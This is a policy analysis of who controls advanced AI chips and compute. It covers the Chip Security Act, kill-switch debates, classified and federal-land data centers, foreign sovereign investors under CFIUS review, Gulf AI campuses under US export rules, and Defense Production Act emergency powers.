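The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. It was close to passing but not yet law on 5 December 2026. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

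House and Senate leaders have since agreed to add the act to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The act allows more than one method. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists options including signals to landmark servers, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and certification by a US-headquartered company that its chips are all accounted for, provided that it keeps continuous and secure control of them. Certification would suit American cloud companies with data centers abroad and could give them an advantage over foreign neoclouds. An August 2025 version gave the Commerce Department a year after enactment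 to introduce the requirement.

Supporters argue that the government can't enforce its export rules without knowing where the chips are. The Commerce Department's export control bureau has few staff to follow chips through shell companies in several countries, but it could at least use failed location checks to decide where to look. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the act, adds that audits would protect sites that stay off the internet for security reasons.

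In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm this, though its decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

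Chipmakers also worry about losing foreign customers. If buyers suspect that American chips send back information about them, they may buy from a Chinese company such as Huawei instead. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over claims that its chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. But Huawei's chips are much less capable, so most buyers would lose a lot of performance by switching.

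Independent researchers disagree about how much tracking would achieve. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little without context. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) concludes that verification is feasible and would produce leads for investigators, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining signals with physical inspections and having an independent body run the servers, since a chipmaker that checked its own customers would have a conflict of interest.

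CSET's position seems the most convincing. Fleet Intelligence suggests that tracking works when customers cooperate, but smugglers won't. A chip that stops responding might be in China, or just broken or offline, and someone would have to visit the site to find out.

### Should anyone be able to switch off chips remotely?

Location checks would let the government find a chip but not stop it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock chips in restricted locations or reduce their performance. Doing so could make smuggled chips much less valuable, and would not require help from whoever held them.

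Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) opposes building kill switches into chips. Nvidia says its chips don't have one, and that adding one would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from 1993 that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users didn't trust it. Nvidia accepts features like a phone's remote wipe, because the user chooses whether to turn them on.

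This argument is strong against compulsory kill switches but weak against location checks, which don't need any power to disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the text it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, unless another part of the law prevents it.

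A remote switch would also change who controls AI compute. A government that wants to stop a cluster now usually has to go through the operator, landlord or utility, each of which can affect only the sites it serves. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips. If all its new chips had a switch, anyone who held or stole the keys could eventually stop most of the world's AI compute.

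## Which compute do defense and intelligence agencies already control?

US defense and intelligence agencies own some large computers, and companies run several isolated clouds for them. Private developers plan much larger AI data centers on military bases and nuclear sites, where the government will mostly be a landlord with no right to use the chips.

The table shows what an agency can normally do under each arrangement without emergency powers.

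| | Who owns the chips | Decide what runs | Stop it | Give the capacity to someone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-owned computer | The government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classified cloud region | Usually the cloud company | Yes, on the capacity it has ordered | Yes | Usually only to other cleared users under the contract |
| Reserved capacity in a commercial cloud | The cloud company | Yes, on its own share | Its own jobs | Only if the contract allows it |
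| Federal land leased to a developer | The developer or its customers | No | By ending the lease or closing the gate, normally only if the lease permits it | The land only, once the lease ends |

### Computers the government owns

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is one of the largest computers the government has disclosed. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, uses it for weapons simulations. Its roughly 44,000 AMD chips are each about as fast as an H100 at 8-bit operations, so it has around 44,000 H100e, about 4% of the capacity at Abilene.

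A contractor runs the laboratory, but the government owns the machine, sets its priorities and can replace the contractor. Intelligence agencies own computers too, though they don't publish how many chips they have.

### Who runs a classified cloud?

A classified region is a group of data centers that handles Secret or Top Secret data and has no connection to the public internet. Amazon opened the first for the CIA in 2014, under a contract worth up to $600 million. Amazon and Microsoft now sell separate Secret and Top Secret clouds, and Oracle has similar regions. Google sells an isolated system that it can install in the customer's building, where Google, another contractor or the customer can run it.

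The cloud company usually owns the servers, even when they are on government property, and its employees administer them. Those employees need security clearances, which the government grants and can withdraw. An agency therefore has a say in who holds the administrator accounts, unlike an AI lab that rents a commercial cluster.

Either the agency or the company can disconnect a classified region. The agency normally controls the secure networks its users connect through, and it can withdraw the security approval the region needs to hold classified data. The company's cleared staff can shut down the servers from inside, but its ordinary staff can't do so from headquarters because the region is isolated from the company's other systems. If the company stopped sending software updates and spare parts, the region would probably keep working for a while and then slowly deteriorate.

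This makes a sudden cut-off much harder than it was for Unit 8200. The unit used Microsoft's ordinary cloud, so Microsoft could disable its subscriptions. The US government also has more favourable contract terms than most AI labs. Its standard terms for buying commercial services require a contractor to keep working during a dispute, but let the government end the contract for its own convenience.

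### How much cloud capacity have the agencies bought?

The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract covering classified and unclassified services. The $9 billion contract value is a cap on orders, not a measure of spending or of chips reserved. Even the full amount is small by the standards of frontier labs, since Anthropic will soon pay SpaceX that much about every three months. The Pentagon's technology agency, DISA, plans a successor contract open to companies beyond these four, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026).

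The intelligence agencies have their own contract, which the CIA awarded in 2020 to the same four companies and IBM. Its value is not public.

Agencies also use government versions of commercial clouds for unclassified work. These have stricter security rules than the ordinary service but are still connected to the internet. An agency can reserve chips there much as a lab does. Without a reservation, it must compete with other customers in a shortage, unless it can use the compulsory powers discussed later. Having the chips doesn't determine which models an agency may run, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses showed.

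The best public indication of future capacity is Amazon's November 2025 announcement that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The investment would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across Amazon's Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions. If all of that power went to computing equipment like Abilene's, it would support about 1.6 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But Amazon did not say how it would split the capacity among the three types of region, and it can build capacity before any agency has agreed to buy it.

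The most important facts about existing regions are secret, including how many AI chips they hold, how heavily those chips are used and which agencies have priority. Spending is a poor measure of AI capacity because agencies also buy a lot of storage and ordinary software. Epoch AI's counts by owner don't help either, because any classified chips they include are probably part of the hyperscalers' 71%.

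### AI data centers on federal land

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites for AI data centers in April 2025. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) asked developers whether they could share computing resources with the department's researchers or give them compute credits, but did not make this a condition.

Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky, is one of the largest projects from that list. The department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate the data center, and NextEra Energy to build and own its power supply. Private investors will provide more than $100 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says it should host computing for the most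 advanced American AI companies. With chips like those at Abilene, 1.8 gigawatts of computing equipment would provide about 2.2 million H100e. The government would own the land under the entire project, but neither document reserves any of the computing for government use.

The Army is also looking for developers to build data centers on its land. In March 2026 it conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). On 19 November it invited proposals for nine more installations. J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the request.

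| Site | Developer | Planned size | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Selected in July 2026; final agreements still to be negotiated at that point |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Selected in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 gigawatts, partly outside the federal site | Announced in March 2026 |
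| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | About 1,384 acres | Conditionally selected in March 2026 |
| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | About 1,201 acres | Conditionally selected in March 2026 |
| Nine Army installations | Not yet chosen | Depends on proposals | Proposals due by 18 January 2027 |

Several of these projects may change or fail. NNSA (2026) says that its choice of Amentum for Savannah River is not a final lease award, and Brookfield does not expect to finish Paducah until 2031.

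The November request differs from the Army's earlier one in what developers would build. It gives first preference to hardened, physically isolated campuses that meet the intelligence agencies' building standard for Top Secret work, ahead of large commercial AI data centers. Such a campus could later house a classified cloud region. The Army would still need a separate contract to use the computers, because meeting the standard only makes a building suitable for such work.

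The Army will consider a data center only if the developer also builds a power plant. The plant has to restore electricity to the base within an hour of a grid failure and supply it for at least 14 days. In a long outage, the Army would therefore have a claim on the data center's power supply but not on its chips.

The larger the plant, the less this would disrupt the computing. A notice for Davis-Monthan, an Air Force base in Arizona, included a request for 30 to 40 megawatts of backup power. Forty megawatts would be 40% of the supply for a 100-megawatt data center, but 4% for a 1-gigawatt campus.

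### What do the leases reserve for the government?

The agencies' documents cover land and electricity in much more detail than compute. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* covers five bases that the department has offered to developers, including Davis-Monthan. Private companies will own and operate the data centers, mainly for commercial customers, and the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees its own use of them. If a developer builds a dedicated power supply, the Air Force wants the first right to buy power during an outage. Any Air Force unit that wanted compute would have to negotiate a separate agreement.

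An earlier Air Force notice for Davis-Monthan, *Commercial Data Center RFI*, raised the possibility that part of the data center could process data for the government. The Energy Department's terms for Idaho National Laboratory similarly let applicants propose sharing computing resources, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). Both were optional for bidders, and an agency could rely on them only if a signed agreement included them.

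The Army describes its data centers as "a critical resource" for military AI. But its January 2026 request for four bases, *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), states that the objective is to maximise the Army's financial return and that the projects must be viable without any commitment from the Army. The leases themselves therefore seem unlikely to supply the Army with compute.

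The law governing military leases would allow a developer to pay part of its rent in compute. The U.S. Code's *Leases* requires at least fair market rent, in cash or in kind, which can include services related to activities on the leased land. The amounts would probably be small, because land is cheap compared with chips. If the Army charged $10,000 an acre each year for the 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and took all the rent in compute, it would receive $13.8 million worth a year. At the price Microsoft pays IREN, that would rent about 1.4 megawatts of computing equipment, or roughly 1,800 H100e.

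The same law stops a lease from committing the military to pay more than $500,000 a year. At IREN's price, that would rent about 64 H100e. A service that wanted to use thousands of chips on its own base would therefore need a separate purchase, and its only obvious advantage over the developer's other customers would be that it is nearby.

The power to terminate a lease is potentially much stronger. By default, a military lease must let the service's civilian head (the Secretary) revoke it at any time. The Secretary can omit this clause if doing so promotes national defense or is in the public interest. Lenders would probably insist on leaving it out, since few would finance a campus that the landlord could close without cause. The Army attached a sample lease to its January request and told bidders that the substantive clauses were not negotiable, so the Army largely decides whether a lease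 can be revoked at any time. Paducah and the other Energy Department sites fall under different leasing laws.

Even if the Army revoked a lease, it would not get a working data center. Many ground leases transfer the buildings to the landowner at the end, but the Army requires its tenant to decommission the project and restore the land to its earlier condition. The January leases would run for 50 years and the November ones for 25, with possible extensions.

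A base commander could have some practical power over the computing before then, by controlling who enters the base. The Air Force plans to move its fences where it can, so that data center staff don't have to enter the base. Where it can't, staff will have to pass the base's security checks. If the commander kept them out, the computing would stop only gradually, as it would if any other landlord locked them out.

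### The government's claim on xAI's data center in Memphis

The federal government has also claimed a military interest in a data center that it neither owns nor leases to anyone. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over the generators in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its data center across the state line in Memphis. In a motion on 1 September 2026, government lawyers argued that the lawsuit threatened national security because the AI work at the site "supports the Department of War's military operations", as quoted by Moltzen (2026), in *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

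The government asked to join the case, arguing that private groups may enforce the Act only when federal regulators choose not to act. The Environmental Protection Agency and Mississippi say that the generators are lawful. As of early September, Judge Debra Brown had not decided whether to let the government join, and she planned an October hearing on whether to restrict the generators while the case continued.

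A successful national security argument would make it harder for someone else to shut down the chips, but it would not give the government title to them or a right to choose what runs on them. A court deciding whether to order a temporary shutdown has to weigh the public interest, and judges often defer to the military on that question. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's sonar training partly for this reason, despite the possible harm to whales.

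The Memphis claim looks weaker than the Navy's, because the Navy was training its own sailors with its own ships, while xAI's site is a commercial data center. The motion refers only generally to military support and doesn't specify how many chips the military uses. If the site is Colossus 2, as its location suggests, xAI rents part of its capacity to Anthropic. A judge could ask whether the military work needs all of the generators or could run on a fraction of the chips, perhaps at another site.

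The claim could still give the government influence over SpaceX, xAI's owner, because a company that depends on federal lawyers to keep its generators running has a reason to give federal customers good terms. That influence would last only as long as the company needed the legal help, and it would be far less reliable than a contract for reserved capacity.

### Does the government own shares in companies that run AI compute?

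The government's best-known stake in the chip industry is in Intel, which makes processors and runs chip factories. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government received no board seat or special access to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business. This right discourages Intel from selling its factories but doesn't entitle any agency to Intel's chips.

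The Pentagon has taken its own stakes in suppliers. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press 2026) lists 15% of the rare earths company MP Materials (worth $400 million), 10% of Trilogy Metals and 40% of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. In January 2026 the Pentagon extended the policy beyond raw materials by committing $1 billion to a missile business owned by L3Harris.

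None of these companies rents out AI compute, and the federal government does not appear to own a stake in any hyperscaler, neocloud or frontier lab. A stake on Intel's terms would give the government little control, because it would have agreed to vote with the existing board. A contract for reserved chips would be more useful, and the Pentagon can already sign one without buying shares.

Press argues that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its investments and that its likely justifications fail. Federal agencies may spend money only on purposes that Congress has authorised. A defender could say that the power to finance important suppliers includes taking shares in return, since this gives taxpayers part of any profit. But a shareholder has continuing interests that a buyer or lender does not, and Congress may not have meant to let the Pentagon become a shareholder.

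The dispute may never reach a court, because someone who has suffered a specific harm would have to sue, and the companies that received the money have little reason to. The Pentagon could therefore invest in a neocloud in the same way before anyone has settled whether doing so is lawful. A neocloud that lenders had stopped funding would be tempted to accept, and the government could ask for priority access to its chips in return.

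## How much control do foreign sovereign investors get?

Foreign state funds own stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and at least one large American data center company. These stakes give them little control over the chips, partly because stronger investor rights can trigger a US government review. Gulf governments have much more power over AI data centers in their own countries, even where American companies run the machines.

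### What do the state funds own?

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has some of the broadest holdings. Its founding partners are the state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42. He also chairs MGX, according to Bu's *Abu Dhabi's MGX raises $50 billion*. MGX has closed a $49 billion AI fund and, in early 2026, co-led funding rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

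The table separates stakes in labs from stakes in data centers. Many of the amounts are announced plans, not money spent.

| Fund | AI labs | Companies that own data centers | Individual campuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX | Aligned Data Centers, bought with partners for about $40 billion | Up to 3 gigawatts planned in France |
| Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | SpaceX, including $3 billion that its company Humain put into xAI | Humain | 500 megawatts planned in Saudi Arabia with xAI |
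| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic and SpaceX | A partnership of more than $3 billion with Blue Owl | A $20 billion venture with Brookfield, mainly in Qatar |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | SpaceX | The AI Infrastructure Partnership, one of Aligned's buyers | None announced |

The funds rarely publish the size of their stakes in labs. But *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX told Bloomberg its Anthropic shares had gained about $20 billion by the end of their first day of trading. The stake was therefore worth at least $20 billion, or about 1.5% of the company. If the shares had doubled in value since MGX bought them, the stake was worth $40 billion, or about 3%.

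Even a 3% stake in Anthropic would give MGX almost no influence over most shareholder votes, because the co-founders control a majority of the voting power. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule even the company's trust.

MGX has more influence over computing at Aligned. When the buyers announced the deal in October 2025, Aligned had more than 5 gigawatts of capacity built or planned. As a landlord, Aligned can cut off its tenants' power but can't choose what they run. MGX shares ownership with BlackRock's infrastructure business and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, and the agreement dividing decisions among them is not public. MGX is also looking for data centers in the Asia Pacific region, according to *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026).

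In France, MGX's partners are the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI lab Mistral. MGX will help pay for the computing capacity, but it has agreed to give Mistral priority access.

Some of the largest state holdings bring almost no influence. Norway's oil fund owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including Nvidia and the hyperscalers. It votes its shares but doesn't negotiate special rights over these companies' chips.

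### When can the US government review a stake?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal or ask the president to block it. The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) allows CFIUS to review both investments that could give a foreigner control of a US business and some smaller investments in sensitive businesses.

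eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters for a company, whether or not the investor uses that power. These matters include selling the company's main assets, closing its facilities, signing or ending significant contracts, and appointing senior managers. The regulation sets no minimum ownership percentage, and its examples show that an investor's rights matter more than the size of its stake.

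| Foreign investor's stake and rights | Control? |
| --- | --- |
| 7%, with a right to end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9%, with vetoes over important matters such as dismissing senior executives | Yes |
| 13%, with one of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20%, with a binding promise to stay passive and a veto over contracts with majority investors | No |
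| 49% of a fund as a limited partner, with no vetoes | No |
| 49% of a fund as a limited partner, with a veto over major investments and a say in board appointments | Yes |

The standard protections include vetoes over bankruptcy and the sale of substantially all the company's assets. Passive partners in data center joint ventures often also want to approve budgets and major contracts. A Gulf fund that owned 10% of an American neocloud and could veto its customer contracts would probably control it in CFIUS's sense, even though the fund could not log in to the company's servers.

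CFIUS also considers whether investors from the same country act together. It could therefore assess MGX's stakes together with those of Mubadala, whose asset management arm co-led a 2025 funding round for Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site.

A smaller stake is open to review if the company deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. The investor must also get at least one of the rights listed in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*: access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or involvement in substantive decisions about the sensitive part of the business. In one official example, a 4% stake with an observer seat is enough.

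Frontier labs probably meet this test through their technology or their users' data. Ordinary AI data centers don't always meet it, although a site near a military base or an undersea cable landing point may bring a foreign investor under CFIUS's jurisdiction, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026).

An investor with 10% of the votes or less can avoid a review for control if its investment is solely passive. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.243 Solely for the purpose of passive investment*, even a stake below 10% is no longer passive if the investor negotiates the right to appoint a director.

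Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS can open a review itself, even after a deal has closed. A state-backed investor has to file at least 30 days before completion if it is buying 25% or more of a sensitive business and a single foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* explains how to count holdings through a chain of companies. A majority owner is treated as owning all of a company, so if a government owns 75% of company B and B owns 51% of the investor, the government's interest in the investor is 75%. If B owned 49%, the government's interest would be 49% of 75%, or about 37%, and this rule would not require a filing.

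The 49% test is based on who owns a fund's manager, so a fund can't avoid it by bringing in outside money. If MGX manages its $49 billion fund and Abu Dhabi owns MGX, the amount that comes from foreign pension funds makes no difference. But a Gulf state that invests in an American-managed fund and gets no access or influence often doesn't have to file anything under eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*.

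### What do mitigation agreements require, and who checks?

If CFIUS finds that a deal poses a risk, it can still approve the deal under a mitigation agreement that sets conditions to reduce the risk. These agreements are normally secret, but their usual terms are well known.

| Usual term | What it is meant to prevent | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No access to technical information | The investor learning how the chips or models work | Employees share it informally |
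| US-citizen directors whom the government approves | The investor directing sensitive decisions through the board | The owner removes them |
| A security officer | Breaches that nobody reports | The officer depends on the company for information |
| Outside audits | False reports of compliance | Auditors find a breach only after it has happened |
| Limits on where data is kept and who may see it | Foreign access to customers' data | Staff set up the access controls wrongly |
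| Forced sale | The investor keeping a stake that has become too risky | A sale takes months and may bring a poor price |

Such terms mostly limit what an investor can learn and whom it can instruct. They don't usually take away its profits or dividends.

G42's investment in the American chip company Cerebras shows how an investor can give up voting rights to get a deal approved. Cerebras changed the terms during the CFIUS review so that G42 would receive nonvoting shares, and in March 2025 it announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment. The change did not reduce Cerebras's dependence on G42, its largest customer, which had supplied 87% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2024.

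CFIUS was monitoring 246 mitigation agreements and conditions at the end of 2023. Before that year it had fined companies only twice in almost half a century, but it imposed six penalties in 2023 and 2024. The Treasury disclosed the largest in 2024, a $60 million fine against the phone company T-Mobile for failing to prevent or promptly report unauthorised access to data in 2020 and 2021.

Investors' power is clearer in a smaller case, in which majority shareholders removed all of a company's independent directors and left it without the security director that its agreement required. CFIUS imposed an $8.5 million penalty, but only after the safeguard had stopped working.

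The Treasury has since raised the maximum fine for breaking an agreement to at least $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a purchase the size of Aligned, the limit would be about $40 billion. It is less certain that CFIUS would find a breach. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the committee had no documented process for making timely decisions about enforcement. The small number of penalties could mean that most companies comply or that violations go unnoticed.

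A forced sale is a much stronger remedy. In May 2024 President Biden ordered the Chinese-backed company MineOne to sell a cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, and gave it 90 days to remove its equipment. In its February 2025 investment policy, the Trump administration promised investors from allied countries faster reviews and fewer open-ended mitigation agreements. Gulf funds are likely to benefit, and CFIUS may come to rely more on its initial review of their investments than on years of monitoring.

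### Who owns and runs the Gulf data centers?

The positions are reversed in the Gulf, where the host state has the land and American companies bring the chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42 leading a group of American partners. The campus will include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

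*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings are complete and have 200 megawatts of capacity. If all of that power went to computing equipment like Abilene's, the buildings would hold about 250,000 H100 equivalents. At 5 gigawatts, the campus could hold about 6.2 million, slightly more than five leading American labs together had at the end of 2025.

G42's data center company, Khazna, is responsible for the Stargate UAE buildings. The partners did not name an owner for the chips when they announced the project. As operators, OpenAI and Oracle should be able to decide what runs on the servers, but G42's side could stop them by shutting off the power or cooling.

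Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get 20% of them, and American companies the other 80%. Emiratis would still control all of the land and electricity.

In a separate arrangement, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 accepted security commitments that the two companies had worked out with the US and UAE governments. According to Reuters, Microsoft could fine G42 for a breach and enforce the commitments through arbitration in London. The US government would have to rely on Microsoft, a large investor in G42, to use these remedies.

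Microsoft also owns chips in the UAE and controls their operation, subject to Emirati law and US licence conditions. By November 2025 it had licences to import the equivalent of 81,900 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, which is only about 26,000 H100e.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in 2025 to build data centers and sell AI services. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and G42 to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. Humain's allowance is equal to 80,000 to 90,000 H100 equivalents. If Humain owns and runs those chips itself, it can decide what runs on them, which MGX can't do at Anthropic.

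### What do US export rules require?

The United States loosened its rules for the UAE in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced AI chips still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
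- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.

MGX is not on the list, but the Commerce Department intends to look favourably on applications involving it. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and asked for the commerce secretary to testify. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family.

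G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again to keep their exemption. The rule does not define a US company. G42 is considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Al Bayan's *G42 considers selling shares to American investors* (2026). If registering in the United States and selling a minority stake were enough to qualify, G42 could become a US company while its current owners kept control.

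The exemptions also don't remove restrictions on Chinese users. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that exporters still need a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips stay in the UAE. They also need one to supply chips for training Chinese companies' models if they know that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

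*Trump unblocks chips for the Emirates despite the Chinese risk* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics feared G42 could rent its capacity to China instead. The separate rule on renting to Chinese companies, which took effect in November, closes much of this gap for large customers. A customer could still evade the rule by using a shell company or splitting its orders, so enforcement depends on who checks the operator's records.

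### Would the US or the host state control the chips in a dispute?

Supporters of the Gulf projects argue that American operators and export rules keep the chips under US control. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, takes a similar view of the July rule, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). An American operator can block a user or wipe a server from abroad, and the US government can pressure that operator at home. The campus will also need several more years of chip deliveries to reach its planned size, and Washington could stop them.

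This argument is strong where Microsoft or Oracle administers the servers. It is much weaker where G42 or the Emirati government does, and the July rule lets both receive chips without an American company in between. Government agencies don't face the April deadline. If an Emirati agency owns and operates a cluster, the UAE could choose which workloads run, stop them or give the capacity to someone else. US leverage would then come mainly from future deliveries, repairs and software updates.

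Those forms of pressure work slowly. At the 9% annual failure rate that McNulty gives for modern data center chips, about three-quarters of a cluster's chips would still work after three years without replacements. They would be falling behind newer chips by then, but they could still train and run AI models.

The host state can act faster because it controls the police, the courts and the power supply. It could stop an American-run cluster within minutes, or detain the staff and demand their passwords. Whether it could lawfully requisition the chips is a separate question. Taking over a working cluster would be harder, because the operator might lock or erase the servers first. But the UAE has G42's engineers, so it could probably get seized machines running again sooner than most countries.

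The United States has the advantage while the campus is growing and American companies run most of it. The UAE's position gets stronger as more chips arrive and as G42 gains the right to run them itself. If relations broke down, the UAE would lose its supply of new chips, and American companies could lose equipment worth tens of billions of dollars.

A third party with no contract or legal claim can also stop the computing. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

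Amazon's control of its own servers did not protect it from this. Cloud companies spread each region over several sites so that one fire or flood can't stop them all, but an attacker can target more than one. Customers with ordinary websites or databases could restart them elsewhere from backups, but a lab that lost a large training cluster would need to find hundreds of thousands of spare chips. A 5-gigawatt campus would put millions of chips in one place.

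The US government approved more exports despite the attacks. In its July rule, it praised the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the looser controls to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy. The UAE relies heavily on American air defence systems. In a regional war, that dependence would probably give Washington more influence over the campus than any chip licence, but the UAE's alliance with the US also makes the campus a more likely target.

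## Can the US president take over private AI compute in an emergency?

No US law clearly allows the president to seize a working AI data center and run it. But the president can probably order a cloud company to serve the government ahead of its other customers. This power comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. For a lab that lost access to its chips this way, the effect might be much the same as a seizure.

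### What can the president order under Title I?

The usual tool is a priority order. The government signs a contract with a company and gives it a rating, and the company must then perform that contract before any unrated ones. Agencies already buy software and IT services this way, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. (Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.)

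The president can also make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. It has barely used that power since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

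Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to reserve capacity for rated orders, which is called a set-aside. It can also direct a company to start or stop an activity, or cap how much of an item a programme may use. A set-aside is the most natural way to obtain part of an AI cluster.

Before using Title I, the president may have to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as conditions for any use of Title I, but the statute itself attaches them to controlling a material's "general distribution" in the marketplace. Rationing AI chips nationwide would therefore require both findings, but an order to a single cloud company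 might not.

A company that willfully disobeys an order can be fined up to $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but the government can also ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a court is much riskier.

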